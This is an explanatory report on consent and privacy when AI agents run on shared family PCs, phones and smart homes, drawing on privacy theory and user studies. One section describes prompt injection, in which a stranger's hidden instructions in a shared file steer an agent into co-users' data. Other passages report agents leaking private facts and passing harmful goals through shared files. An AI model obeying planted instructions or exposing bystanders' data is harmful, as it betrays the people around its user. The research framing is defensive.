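The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives individual agreement a deeper basis with her theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting it came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she says that gathering and passing on information must suit the setting and follow its norms about who may tell whom. She developed the idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice" and used it to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. The fuller form of the theory describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject and type, and by the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence.

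Suppose an accountant sends Daniel his tax papers in confidence, and he puts them in the Public folder so that Maria can print them. Leah's agent then reads them while looking for pictures. Windows treats Maria's access and the agent's access alike, because both accounts have permission. Under Nissenbaum's theory, they are different flows of information, because the recipient and the terms have changed. Daniel did not give up his interest in the papers by sharing them with one person for one purpose.

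Agents also challenge the theory. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses data such as bare GPS coordinates, which seem meaningless and therefore not covered by norms about particular kinds of information. An agent can infer something meaningful from such data. A family may never have thought about a norm for a list of times when a door opened, but an agent could infer from that list that "Leah is home alone until six," which clearly falls under one.

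The theory nevertheless identifies a kind of failure that ordinary security testing would miss. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) introduced a benchmark of multi-step tasks for agents and found that most leaks occurred on steps where the agent completed its task but shared more than the recipients had authority to know. This result comes from a benchmark, not from homes or offices, but it suggests that someone who checks only whether the task was done will often miss the leak.

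Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that asking people to read a notice and agree is fundamentally flawed because it assumes they can understand every relevant fact when they choose. She does not think better notices would fix this. She wants norms for each setting that limit what companies may collect and share, whatever an individual clicks. Her theory therefore supports the complaint that Maria cannot agree for Daniel, but gives much less support to asking Daniel instead. Jin and colleagues also stop short of requiring everyone's agreement. They ask whether affected people have "meaningful awareness, voice, or recourse", which a notice and a way to complain might satisfy.

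Norms can be unfair, too. Some families expect a husband to read his wife's messages, and their norms would permit an agent to help him. Nissenbaum's theory lets critics judge a setting's norms by the values the setting serves, but a family may also disagree about those values. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical essay, calls her theory perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, but privacy law in the United States still relies largely on notice and choice.

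The most practical objection to individual agreement is that it would let one person block everyone else. If Leah needed Daniel's agreement before she could use an agent, he could deny her something that may not affect him at all. Supporters can reply that asking each person doesn't have to mean requiring a unanimous vote. Where a feature works separately for each account, Daniel can keep it off for himself while Leah turns it on, as with Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen. This reply works for most of what happens on the PC, but not for a hallway camera. The camera can't be on for some people who walk past and off for others, so individual agreement would require unanimity.

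Asking everyone a device affects would also mean asking people who are there only briefly. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that smart speakers and doorbell cameras affect friends, babysitters and delivery drivers, and that a driver in a hurry has no time to consider a privacy choice.

### Protective limits

Levy and Schneier give the most developed argument for protective limits, although they wrote in 2020 about devices in general. They study what they call intimate threats, in which a spouse, parent, child, friend or carer violates the privacy of someone close to them. The person doing so may mean well. These relationships are distinctive because one side often has power over the other, through money, age, expertise, custom or law, and may also have the authority to make the other's decisions.

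Levy and Schneier show how this authority defeats consent. If a nursing-home resident with dementia cannot agree to a camera in the room, the decision usually passes to a representative, most often the relative who wants the camera. The relative who will do the monitoring then consents to it on the resident's behalf. Seven US states had made rules about such cameras since 2001, and most of those rules did not account for disagreement between a resident and a relative.

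Authority can also come from a product's design. The person who pays for a family phone plan may be able to see everyone's data, and the person who installs a smart-home system often does not consult the others. Maria has this kind of authority over the PC. Nobody gave it to her so that she could speak for Daniel, but when she clicks "Turn on", the setting also applies to his account.

Asking Daniel directly would avoid that problem but could create a worse one if Maria were controlling. Levy and Schneier call it the "blank slate" problem. In ordinary security, someone whose account is under attack should change the password to shut the attacker out. In an abusive relationship, the attacker notices when the information stops, and may take this as distrust and respond with further abuse. They criticise Apple's iPhone software because, when Alice stopped sharing her location with Bob, the phone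 told him in their message thread, and she apparently could not prevent it.

The same could happen if every account on the PC had its own agent setting. A controlling partner could ask why Daniel's was off, and might insist on seeing it. The default matters because people don't have to explain a setting they never had to change. Levy and Schneier's example of a bad default is Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched in 2010. It automatically built each new user's circle from the people they emailed and chatted with most, and in some cases this put people who had left abusive partners in physical danger.

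Their recommendations mostly concern what the stronger person can do. They want designers to stop treating a household as a unit, and to protect everyone a device affects as well as the customer who paid for it. Nobody should be able to look at another person's data secretly. One way to prevent this is an access trail that shows people who has viewed their information, as Norway does for searches of public salary records. People should be able to change their own settings discreetly, and systems should help them separate joint accounts when a relationship ends.

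Two of these recommendations, one for visibility and one for concealment, apply to different people. The observer may not hide the observation, but the person observed may hide a refusal. A Windows PC that followed both rules would tell Daniel when Maria turned agents on, but would not tell Maria when he chose "Never allow". It might also prevent her from locking automatic actions on for his account, which Copilot's Cowork policy lets an administrator do. These applications to agents are inferences from Levy and Schneier's principles.

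People can still look after one another under limits of this kind. Levy and Schneier praise License+, an app for monitoring teenage drivers, because it shows parents only which city the driver is in and stops after 100 hours of use. That is enough time to coach a new driver, and the limits apply even if a nervous parent wants more monitoring and the teenager feels unable to object.

Collective agreement is another way to protect people who cannot negotiate for themselves. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes assemblies whose conclusions would shape the rules on data. For smart homes, it suggests that an assembly's findings could set the default privacy settings, which might differ for residents and visitors and for different types of data. The paper discusses smart homes only briefly, and there is no evidence yet of how well this would work. The proposal is appealing because of its scale,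 since a vote within Maria's family would reproduce whatever power she has there, while a larger assembly of strangers would not be afraid of her.

Many people will think that such protections intrude on families that do not need them. Levy and Schneier concede much of this, saying that some monitoring is inevitable, desirable and perhaps even necessary, that parents have a legal and moral duty to supervise their children, and that some partners want each other to know where they are. An elderly father may want his daughter's agent to read his post and pay his bills. A manufacturer that prevented this to protect him would be overruling the only person whose consent was needed.

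Supporters can answer that they mainly want to limit secrecy and irreversible control, and that these limits would burden most families very little. Maria loses nothing if Windows notifies Daniel of what she has done, unless she did not want him to know. The father could still share his post, and stop sharing it without justifying himself. This answer is less convincing for fixed restrictions such as the 100-hour limit, because someone outside the family has to decide how much care is enough.

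Limits are also subject to the sixth law of security, since an administrator determined to spy can install software that ignores them. Levy and Schneier accept that making monitoring easier to discover will not solve the problem, and that software cannot detect every case in which one person is acting under threat from another. The "could do it anyway" argument therefore has some force here, because design has to work alongside law and outside help, but it is not a reason to leave the limits out.

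### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts, such as whom the agents affect. Administrator's choice is most attractive if agents affect only the people who use them, since permission requests go to whoever gave the agent its task. Daniel may never start an agent and so never receive a request, even if other people's agents read things about him. Technical protections have the same weakness. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* describes a headset system that crops what its camera sees, to reduce exposure, and asks the user, but not the people in the picture, to confirm before it uploads the result. The review lists ways to involve those people, including real-time consent, visible signs of recording and an opt-out for bystanders, but these are mostly proposals.

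A second disagreement is about whether people are free to refuse. If Daniel can say no and face nothing worse than a short argument, individual agreement protects him quite well, and fixed limits may be unnecessary. But an employee who refuses may worry about losing their job, and an abused partner may be in danger. The answer could easily differ between the three groups, and if so, a rule that suits a happy family would be wrong for an office. Manufacturers make this harder by selling the same operating system to all of them, usually without any way of knowing the relationship between the people around a device.

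Individual agreement also depends on whether a system can ask everyone. Windows can ask whoever is signed in, but a smart speaker can at best ask whoever is talking. Even on a PC, one question at the start would not cover leaks like those in *PrivacyFlow*, which occurred at particular steps of tasks that otherwise went well. To catch them, the system would have to ask more often and about smaller things, and people tend to stop reading questions they see many times a day.

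Administrator's choice and individual agreement both assume that a person who answers a permission request has consented. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests from agents, asked its sixteen participants about their habits before the experiment began. Only three said they read the requests carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Sixteen people are too few for a general estimate. All of them already used AI agents, nine of them every day, so Leah may well read the requests less carefully than they did.

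## Do agents affect people who never use them?

The argument for letting the administrator choose partly assumes that agents affect only the people who use them. Experiments show that assistants can expose or mislead people who don't use them, although very few of those experiments involved a household.

### What researchers have studied

The broadest survey is *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a scoping review that Yulin Chen and three colleagues completed in September 2026. It maps studies in which an assistant designed around one user came to involve other people, but does not combine their results into one estimate.

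The reviewers searched five research databases for work from January 2022 onwards and found 4,086 records, or 3,470 without duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 237 in full and rejected 189, mostly because the study did not concern an assistant organised around one person (118) or did not connect other people's involvement to a definite risk (65). They found ten more studies through Google Scholar and by following citations, which brought the total to 58. Thirty of these are preprints, and 38 date from 2026.

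The reviewers extracted 118 "risk instances" from the 58 studies. Each is the smallest case with a traceable link from an assistant built for one person, through somebody else's involvement, to a particular risk. Ninety-four instances rest on evidence from the study itself, such as an experiment, a benchmark or interviews. The other 24 are conceptual, meaning the researchers argued for the risk or illustrated it without demonstrating it.

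The reviewers found five ways in which an assistant built for one user comes to involve others:

- Several people use the same assistant, for example through one account or one smart speaker.
- One person's assistant deals with other people on that person's behalf, by writing to them or negotiating with them.
- People with separate accounts depend on the same machinery behind the scenes, such as a common memory.
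- Someone who does not use the assistant appears in the messages or files of someone who does.
- Microphones or cameras pick up people who happen to be nearby.

Some instances involved more than one kind of person, so the reviewers counted 123 involvements. They classed only 23 as indirect, meaning that the person never operated the assistant: 15 people came within range of a sensor or of something the assistant did, and eight appeared in someone else's data. The figure of 23 probably understates how many people had no choice. The reviewers classed another 41 involvements as direct because the person communicated with the user through the assistant, but someone who receives an email that Maria's agent wrote has not decided to use an agent either.

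The reviewers warn that these counts reflect what researchers have written about and do not measure how often a risk occurs or how serious it is. One study supplied eight of the 118 instances. Because the reviewers included only studies that identified a risk, they could not have found that agents usually do not affect other people. Only six instances came from households and families, compared with 31 from companies and other organisations.

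The largest group of risks, 52 of the 118, concerns information that passes from one person to another when it should not. This group also has the weakest support, since 16 of its 52 instances are conceptual, compared with 8 of the other 66.

Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 instances, or 27 per cent. They had only proposed responses to another 70, and the reviewers found none for the remaining 16.

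A co-user like Daniel can be exposed in three ways. He may leave data where other people's agents can reach it, other people may have data about him in their own files, or an agent may do something that affects him.

### Data in shared places

The clearest example is the Windows Public folder, where Leah's agent can open any file Daniel has left. People also share other places on a device without knowing they exist.

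*Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis* (Sen and Liu, 2026) describes an app that answers questions about a person's Google Calendar. Its developers built it for one user on one computer. To save time, it temporarily stores recent answers under the wording of the question, without recording who asked. When two people install the app on the same server and both ask what is on today, the app shows whoever asks second the other person's appointments.

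Neither person was careless, and neither could have known about the cache. Sen and Liu wrote a tool that traces each user's data through a program's code and flags any point where two users' data meet, and it flagged this cache. They have not yet added the step that would confirm such leaks by running the program, so the leak rate for this example has not been measured. The example suggests that separate accounts on a family PC would offer little protection against an app that keeps one store for the whole machine, because the app itself would reveal the answer.

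An agent's memory can also let one person's habits spoil another person's results. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of shared agent. One answers questions about hospital records and keeps a common memory. The other helps a simulated team on Slack and sees everyone's earlier conversations. The researchers wrote 34 harmless instructions that made sense for the person giving them. For example, one user might explain that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong count.

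The researchers ran the later user's task with and without the earlier conversation in memory, using only tasks that the agent got right without it. The earlier conversation changed the result in 60 per cent of runs on one set of hospital records, 71 per cent on another and 57 per cent on Slack. On one of the hospital sets, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers, so the later user had no sign that anything was wrong.

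These rates are high partly because the researchers chose instructions that would mislead someone else and paired them with related tasks. The figures show what happens once a misleading instruction is in the memory, but not how often one gets there. All the runs used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Still, the same problem could arise outside a hospital. If Leah had told a shared assistant that the weekend starts on Friday afternoon, Daniel could end up with a Friday booking.

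Yang and colleagues also tried a filter that removes personal preferences and local rules from each conversation before the agent stores it. It cut the Slack rate from 57 to 6 per cent. The rates on the hospital records were still 33 and 41 per cent, because the filter cleaned the text but not the program code that the agent had saved, which still followed the old rule. The reviewers count this filter among their 32 implemented or tested responses, so a response on that list may solve only part of the problem.

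Keeping each user's memories separate works better against outright disclosure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which an agent searched one pooled memory and returned another user's entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of search results each blocked this. These measures are fairly simple to build once a developer knows that several people will use the product.

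Voice assistants can also affect people who share a room. In one experiment in the review, a person told an assistant something sensitive and it revealed this to the next person who asked. Recognising voices helps, but assistants have also mistaken a nearby speaker, or someone who sounds similar, for the main user. The reviewers found no tests of safeguards against accepting a similar voice as the owner's. This matters in families, where a mother and daughter may sound alike.

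### Data about a person in someone else's files

Even if Daniel emptied the Public folder and never spoke to the kitchen speaker, Maria's files would still contain a lot of information about him. She has his messages, photographs of him, emails from his sister about his health, and a calendar with his appointments. When her agent requests access to her folders, Windows prompts only Maria for permission.

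The Jerusalem Post reported a similar arrangement on the Mac, where an OpenAI plugin lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats and send replies. The user has to grant access, but the other people in those conversations are not asked and have no way of knowing that the plugin is there. Some critics called it "spyware", while others thought that unfair.

The objection to the word is partly right. Anyone who writes to Maria accepts that she may reread the message, search for it or describe it to a friend. An agent that finds last month's message about a dinner does nothing she could not do by scrolling. There is more reason for concern when the agent draws a conclusion from many items at once. Maria might have a calendar appointment every other Tuesday, a pharmacy receipt, and a message in which Daniel says he is too tired to go out. She may never have connected these,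 and Daniel may have preferred that she didn't.

According to the review, Kim and Lee found in *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (2026) that an agent with access to one person's archive could combine details scattered across messages, emails, calendars and documents to make sensitive inferences about people connected with that person. Relatives and colleagues are the most likely subjects of these inferences, since they appear in an archive most often.

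*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) attributes this to the agents' objective, which rewards helpfulness more than it penalises intrusion, so an agent gathers as much as it can from every tool it has and looks for connections. If this is right, the inference comes from the same behaviour that makes an agent good at research. It would be hard to train away without making the agent worse at its job, though a system could limit what an agent collects for a given task.

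*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants would reveal private information in 562 artificial workplace chats. In each, an assistant spoke for one member of a team and had notes about that person. The notes mixed something private, such as an illness, with its practical consequences, such as a need to avoid extra work. The chat ended with a colleague asking the assistant a reasonable question. In this example, a good answer would turn down the extra work without mentioning the illness. Another AI model judged whether each reply revealed the private fact, either outright or by clear implication.

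The researchers gave each model two versions of the same material. Only the colleague who asked would see the reply in the first version, while the whole group would see it in the second. Both versions included a note about who should not learn the private information.

| Model | Replies that leaked, one reader | Replies that leaked, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% |
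| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 61% |

All seven models except Llama 3.1 8B leaked more in front of a group. Without the note, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49 per cent of group chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. A strict privacy instruction cut both rates to about 9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of useful replies from 82 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 75 to 66 per cent for Gemini. The smaller models, which people can run on their own computers and often choose for privacy, leaked most.

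The errors also changed as models improved. Weak models failed to track who was in the conversation. Among stronger models, a growing share of leaks came from those that had correctly answered test questions about who was present and what was appropriate to share.

In Ruzzetti and colleagues' chats, the private facts belonged to the assistant's own user, so the test does not directly cover Daniel's situation. The researchers also explicitly exclude family groups from its scope. It would be surprising, though, if an assistant protected a third person's secrets better than its own user's. Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the exact percentages are likely out of date.

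### Actions that touch others

An agent can also affect Daniel without revealing anything about him. The review describes scheduling agents that committed to a plan before finding out whether everyone affected was free, and group travel planners that left out some people's preferences. In a family, Maria's agent might book Leah's dental appointment on the morning of an exam because the exam was only in Leah's calendar. Stricter privacy would make this mistake more likely, since the agent would have needed to see Leah's data to avoid it.

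Shared assistants also have trouble deciding whose instructions to follow. In some of the studies, an assistant obeyed the person with less authority or handled conflicting requests inconsistently. Companies can write down who outranks whom, but most families have never agreed on who controls the thermostat. An assistant that applied one person's preferred temperature to everyone would be making that decision for them.

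People affected by an agent's actions may not know that an agent was involved. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online sign-in standards, South (2025) found that other systems often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own. He recommends that an agent prove what it may do on someone's behalf while remaining identifiable as separate from that person. He also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people.

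The separate agent account in Windows partly addresses this. Its record of what the agent did helps Maria, but it helps Daniel's sister less, because she receives an email from Maria's address and cannot see the record.

Earlier research on leaks from agents mostly looked at attackers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, examines leaks during harmless requests.

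### When a stranger's text steers the agent

Prompt injection adds the risk of an attacker who may have no connection with the household and needs only to hide instructions where an agent is likely to read them, such as on a web page or in an email or document. Jin and colleagues group the possible aims into redirecting the agent from its task, extracting data, and causing damage such as deleted files or unauthorised messages. They also repeat security researchers' distinction between threats to an agent and threats through it; co-users mostly face the second kind.

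Suppose Leah downloads a free game guide in which a stranger has hidden instructions, and saves it in the Public folder. Maria later asks her agent to tidy that folder. If the agent follows the instructions, it acts with whatever access Maria has given it, including everything else in the Public folder, any online account she has connected, and her own folders if she has allowed them. The agent can then access Daniel's tax papers, although he has never used an agent and did not download the guide.

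Leah's file therefore puts Maria's agent at risk through the shared folder, and Maria's permissions in turn put Daniel's papers at risk. Even if Daniel refuses every request Windows shows him, he remains exposed, because his exposure depends on what Maria has allowed and how well her agent resists the trick. This example is an inference from how such systems work. Neither it nor the research described here shows how often prompt injection harms people who share a device.

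Jin and colleagues warn that hostile content may survive in an agent's stored sessions and affect later ones, and that in a system several people share, another user can be the source of that content. The risk from other users requires shared memory or weak separation between users, so it is avoidable. Influence through shared files is harder to rule out. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their dedicated memory, and some of the agents still passed the goals to later agents through shared files. Separate agent accounts would not prevent this if they can all open the same folder.

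Least-privilege access, which gives an agent only what its task needs, limits how much a hijacked agent can do. Asking for fresh approval before a serious action gives someone a chance to stop it. The reviewers found tests of both. On a shared PC, however, the request goes to Maria, who may not know that the folder her agent is about to empty contains the only copy of Daniel's papers.

### What a separate agent account can block

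The separate agent account that Microsoft described for the Windows preview in December 2025 protects against some of these exposures better than others. The entries below are inferences from that description.

| Exposure | What the account blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data in shared places | Access by Maria's agent to Daniel's own folders | The Public folder, shared online calendars, and any cache or memory that an app keeps for everyone |
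| Data about a person in someone else's files | Nothing, once Maria has let the agent into her folders | Whatever those folders contain about Daniel, and whatever the agent can infer from it |
| Actions that touch others | Changes to Daniel's own folders or to device-wide settings | Messages, bookings, shared calendars, and changes to files in shared folders |

Account boundaries can't protect Daniel when a letter about his illness is in Maria's Documents folder, because Maria owns the letter and has permission to read it. A different kind of protection, called information-flow control, labels data by its origin and restricts where it may go. In principle, it could let an agent use Maria's calendar to find a free evening while preventing it from putting Daniel's appointments into an email. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that, of the mechanisms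 it examined, only this one covers both leaks from combining data and inferences drawn across sessions, and that these are the least protected risks.

But information-flow control needs someone to attach the labels. Windows records that the letter belongs to Maria's account but has no field for the person the letter is about. Maria could add that herself, or an AI model could read her files and guess, but then one more system would have access to everything she has about Daniel.

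## Can people who share a home object?

Windows shows the request for access to Daniel's folders in his own account. The request protects him only if he uses that account, knows that agents are on, and is willing to refuse even if Maria asks him why. For nearly two decades, researchers have studied how households handle such issues, though mostly with computers, speakers and chatbots rather than agents.

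### Accounts that nobody switches to

In *Yours, Mine and Ours?*, Brush and Inkpen (2007) studied which televisions, phones and computers 15 American families owned, where they kept them and how much they shared them. Sharing was widespread, and families shared their computers in many ways. Brush and Inkpen suggested that new devices should work like household appliances, which anyone can pick up and use, but also let people reach a personal profile.

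Egelman, Brush and Inkpen (2008), in *Family Accounts*, tested a compromise between individual profiles and a single shared profile with 16 families. Eight of the families had a profile for each person on their home computer, and the other eight shared one profile. The new design let people move to their own profile without interrupting what they were doing, but the researchers observed that people tended to switch only when a task needed some privacy or personalisation.

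This habit is sensible for tasks such as checking the weather, which don't need a private profile. It works less well with agents, because people judge how sensitive a file is when they save it, and an agent may read it much later alongside everything else in the account. Suppose Daniel downloads a letter from his pension provider while Maria's account is open. Months later, Maria lets an agent into her Downloads folder. Windows treats the letter as hers, so it prompts only her, or nobody if she has chosen "Allow Always". Daniel may have chosen "Never allow" in his own account, but that setting doesn't protect a letter saved in Maria's.

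Sharing an account also makes it unclear who answered a permission request. If Leah gives an agent a task while using Maria's account, Leah's answer counts as Maria's. Because Maria is an administrator, Leah could probably also turn on the device-wide setting from that account. These are inferences from how Windows accounts work, but they suggest that safeguards tied to accounts can fail even when everyone in a family is honest.

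Phones have not ended device sharing. *She'll just grab any device that's closer* (Matthews, Liao and Berkovich, 2016), a study of sharing among household members and their relations, reports that people commonly shared both devices and accounts, including mobile phones they thought of as personal. A child may watch videos on a parent's account, for example, or one spouse may set up a device for the other. A borrowed phone usually stays signed in to its owner's services, so a friend who borrows Maria's phone to look at a map might also be able to ask Maria's agent what is in her email.

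The two family studies are small and nearly twenty years old, and many households now own enough devices to share less. The studies are better evidence of why people leave separate accounts unused than of how many do so today.

### Living with devices that someone else set up

In a smart home, one person usually chooses the devices and sets them up. For *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) interviewed 18 people who lived with others in smart homes and also questioned them during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Other residents voiced few concerns about privacy, but most of the 18 had brought the devices into the home themselves, which Geeng and Roesner thought might explain the result. An administrator would probably report that nobody minds the devices, and might sincerely believe it, even if other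 residents did mind.

Koshy and colleagues (2021) studied the other residents, whom they call passenger users. Their paper's title quotes one of them, "We Just Use What They Give Us". A resident might say this because they are happy to leave the setup to a partner, or because they have given up on being consulted. An app that records only complaints would treat both cases alike.

He and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, asked 425 people online who should be able to use which functions of smart-home devices. The answers differed sharply between functions of the same device and also depended on who wanted to use the function. For example, a parent might let a babysitter play music on a speaker but not shop with it. This counts against a single switch for a whole home, because people who accept one function may object to another.

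In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in the UK described their own homes as well as their employers'. In many households, men managed the settings and permissions, while women were more often the people whose data the devices collected. One participant described a man who thought he should control the cameras because he saw himself as head of the family. Another said that her family relied on mutual trust and asked for explicit consent, which she contrasted with a job. Participants often administered the devices in their own homes, and some considered other people's privacy. One had placed a camera in a parent's home so that it did not cover private areas or the neighbour's property.

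The study doesn't show how many British homes follow either pattern. It suggests that having little say at work made some of these people more careful administrators. It also shows why a rule about administrators can't be neutral between men and women if men set things up more often.

Several things could keep a passenger user quiet. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025), summarising earlier research, lists power, social norms and technical expertise among the influences on how people view smart home devices. Daniel might feel he doesn't understand the speakers well enough to argue about them. He also depends on Maria to repair them, and he might enjoy asking for music in the kitchen but dislike the camera in the hall.

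He might also not know. Google has at least once designed a way to tell him. Its undated help page on Public Preview, an early-access programme for the Google Home app, says that other people in the home are notified when a household member opts in to experimental AI features, including searching camera footage by asking questions about it. Google also says that the person who opts in can't choose individual features, so Maria would have to accept them all. The page describes no way for Daniel to refuse once he is notified. He would at least know whom to talk to, which he wouldn't learn from the process described in the later pages on Gemini for Home.

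### A phone that the family has to share

Some families share their only device, so members can't avoid an unwelcome change by using another. For *Digital Privacy Challenges with Shared Mobile Phone Use in Bangladesh* (2017), Ahmed and colleagues spoke to 72 people about how their families shared phones. Families shared partly because of the cost, but also because sharing was an ordinary part of social life. Power within the family affected how they shared, and the privacy of women's data suffered in particular.

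Women in such families often protect themselves without openly refusing. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Sambasivan and colleagues, in which women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh kept some privacy on shared phones by locking apps, routinely deleting records and not using the phone in front of others. Deleting a message may raise fewer questions than locking an app, because anyone who picks up the phone can see the lock.

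An agent could undo some of this work. If it has already summarised a conversation or saved it to memory, a woman who deletes the messages may leave a copy behind, and she might not know the copy exists because someone else turned on the agent. Her relatives could also learn a great deal by asking the agent one question, without having to look through the phone while she is out of the room. "Delete your history" would therefore be weaker advice for a woman who shares a phone in Dhaka than for someone with their own phone. This is a prediction based on how agents store what they read, and nobody has yet tested it on shared phones in South Asia.

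### What people do when others can read their chats

The best recent evidence comes from people who share a chatbot subscription. They share mainly because subscriptions are expensive, even though the products are designed for one user and OpenAI's terms prohibit account sharing. This arrangement resembles a home where one person has turned on an AI system for everyone, because one person holds the account and the others live with how it works.

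Song and colleagues surveyed 245 adults in South Korea who shared AI accounts, then interviewed 36 people. Three-quarters of those surveyed mainly used ChatGPT. People most often shared with family members (45 per cent), followed by friends (26 per cent) and coworkers (23 per cent), while 8 per cent shared with strangers. About a fifth did not know how many people used their account, so they could not tell who might be reading their questions.

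The survey also asked what rules people followed. Song and colleagues sorted 91 statements about rules, and 57 of them concerned privacy. Some told people not to read others' chats. Others told anyone with a sensitive question to delete it afterwards, which leaves the person at risk to protect themselves. The rest were about sharing out the usage limits and not disturbing other people's work. Many of these rules were known to only one person. A married couple who shared an account gave opposite answers in their interviews, one saying that they could read each other's chats and the other that spouses should respect each other's privacy.

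Paying for an account also gave people authority over it. One owner who let others use the account for free wanted full control, including the right to delete anything, explaining, "It's my account and I'm the one paying for it." This is a small-scale version of the property argument for administrators, and people made it only occasionally. In other groups, members who knew one another well agreed on rules together, and people who split the cost negotiated more actively.

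Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted breaking the privacy rule by looking at someone else's chats. Looking usually left no trace. Some were curious, while others wanted to check on a particular person, see whether the account was busy or learn how other people phrased their requests. One kept an eye on a younger sibling's use and felt a duty to step in if the sibling was using the chatbot badly. The rule was also almost impossible to enforce, because anyone checking whether others obeyed it would have to look through the account.

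People who expected others to read their chats changed how they used the chatbot, which Song and colleagues call an observer effect. Some wrote more politely or left out personal questions. One participant wanted a fortune told from a birth date but didn't ask after thinking about the others on the account. Some participants deleted chats, used temporary ones, or opened a free account for anything private. One deleted everything so that coworkers would not form "unnecessary impressions".

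Hardly any of this involved telling anyone to stop. One interviewee pretended not to mind a problem, afraid that raising it would sour the mood in the group. This person owned the account and considered changing the password, but feared an argument. If an owner would rather put up with a problem than mention it, a member who pays nothing probably finds it even harder to object.

Some people saw benefits in the shared chats. Several learned better ways to write requests by reading other people's. One found out that her brother had a stomach illness, and she was glad to know. Some left questions in the history on purpose, hoping to help or impress the others. But the shared history also caused trouble between couples. One man asked the chatbot whether his girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and he soon had to explain himself to her because she had read it.

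Some people preferred sharing with strangers, since a stranger who reads an embarrassing question doesn't know who asked it. But strangers may also see private information in the chat history. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (Alzahrani and Sharma, 2026), a study of young people's use of AI in Saudi Arabia, quotes a post by someone who had bought access to a shared ChatGPT account. The buyer found a girl's photographs and medical information in the history and thought she probably didn't know anyone else was using the account.

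Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and they relied on people's own accounts of what they did. This means 30 out of 36 is not an estimate for Korea or any other country. If anything, people may snoop more than they admit. The researchers also note that Korean culture tends to put the group first, which may make people more reluctant to object than they would be elsewhere.

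The findings suggest that Daniel's silence is poor evidence that he agrees. If Maria hears no complaints about the agents, he may be content, or he may have started keeping his papers at work. Maria could find out which only by asking him, and he might not answer frankly.

Daniel also has fewer choices than the people in Korea. They could delete a question because they had typed it, but he can't delete what Maria's agent has concluded from her own messages about him. They could leave the shared account and open a free one in a few minutes. Giving up the family PC would be harder for him, and he can't avoid the hallway camera without moving out. When objecting might bring punishment as well as awkwardness, as it can with a controlling partner, quiet workarounds may be the only safe choice.

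### What a parent may decide for a child

Maria has a better claim to decide for Leah than for Daniel because parents are responsible for their children, not because she administers the PC. Daniel is also Leah's parent and has the same responsibility, but only Maria could use the switch in the Windows preview. If Leah had set up the computer, she could have turned agents on for both of her parents, and neither could have turned them off from a standard account.

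Studies of families and AI describe several ways parents use their authority. Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 families about how they used ChatGPT, separately and together. They describe six types of family, which they label skeptical, cautious, hands-on, together, trusting and independent. Some parents read the chat history, checked their children's questions before the children sent them, or required permission for each use. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of how parents and teenagers discuss AI companions online, sums up these strategies in four categories: instructing, restricting, using the system together and supervising.

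These strategies affect children very differently. A parent who sits beside a seven-year-old and types with her can explain an odd answer right away, and the child can see that her parent is there. A parent who reads the history at night supervises just as closely, but the child may think she was alone. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* describes reading the history as a risk, because visible histories reduced children's control over what would otherwise have been their own use.

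Zhang and colleagues interviewed the children with a parent present, so it is hard to know what the children themselves thought. Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed eight children aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers. They interviewed the first child together with a parent, at the parent's request, and noticed that the child's answers mirrored the parent's. They then interviewed parents and children separately in all the other families.

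Children in the separate interviews said they used their mother's account or shared one with the whole family. The youngest to describe this, a seven-year-old girl, had asked ChatGPT how to make up with her siblings. Parents expected openness on a shared account, while children wanted to keep some subjects private. One child was uneasy about parents seeing the history and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats because they "could contain personal stuff". Adults in Korea had a similar objection but didn't voice it. The study included only eight children, all Saudi, so it can't show how common the feeling is, but it is probably not rare among teenagers elsewhere.

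Reading the chats can also protect a child. One mother in the Saudi study learned from them that other children were bullying hers, which she would have missed if she had promised never to look. But parents don't always welcome what they find. In the Korean study, an account owner read what her son had written about his feelings after a scolding and thought it might have been better not to know.

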